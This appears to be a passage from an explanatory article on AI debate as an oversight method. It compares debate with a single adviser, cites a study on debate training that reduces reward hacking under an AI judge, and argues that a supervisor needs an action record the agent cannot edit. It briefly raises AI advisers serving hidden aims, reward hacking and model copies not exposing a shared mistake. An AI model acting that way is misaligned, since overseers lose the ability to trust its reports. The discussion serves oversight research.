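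A single adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline to compare debate with. If a real adviser is right 90% of the time and the judge always agrees, the judge is right 90% of the time, which is better than judges did in either human or AI debates. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or whose aims it serves. It is also useful in training, where a judge who is harder to mislead gives a better reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies it to training with an AI judge.

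Two copies of the same model may share a mistake, and then neither will point it out. The debaters in the story experiments also had to work with a text they had not written, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Similarly, an AI agent's supervisor would need a complete record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit, and a second adviser with the time and access to read it.
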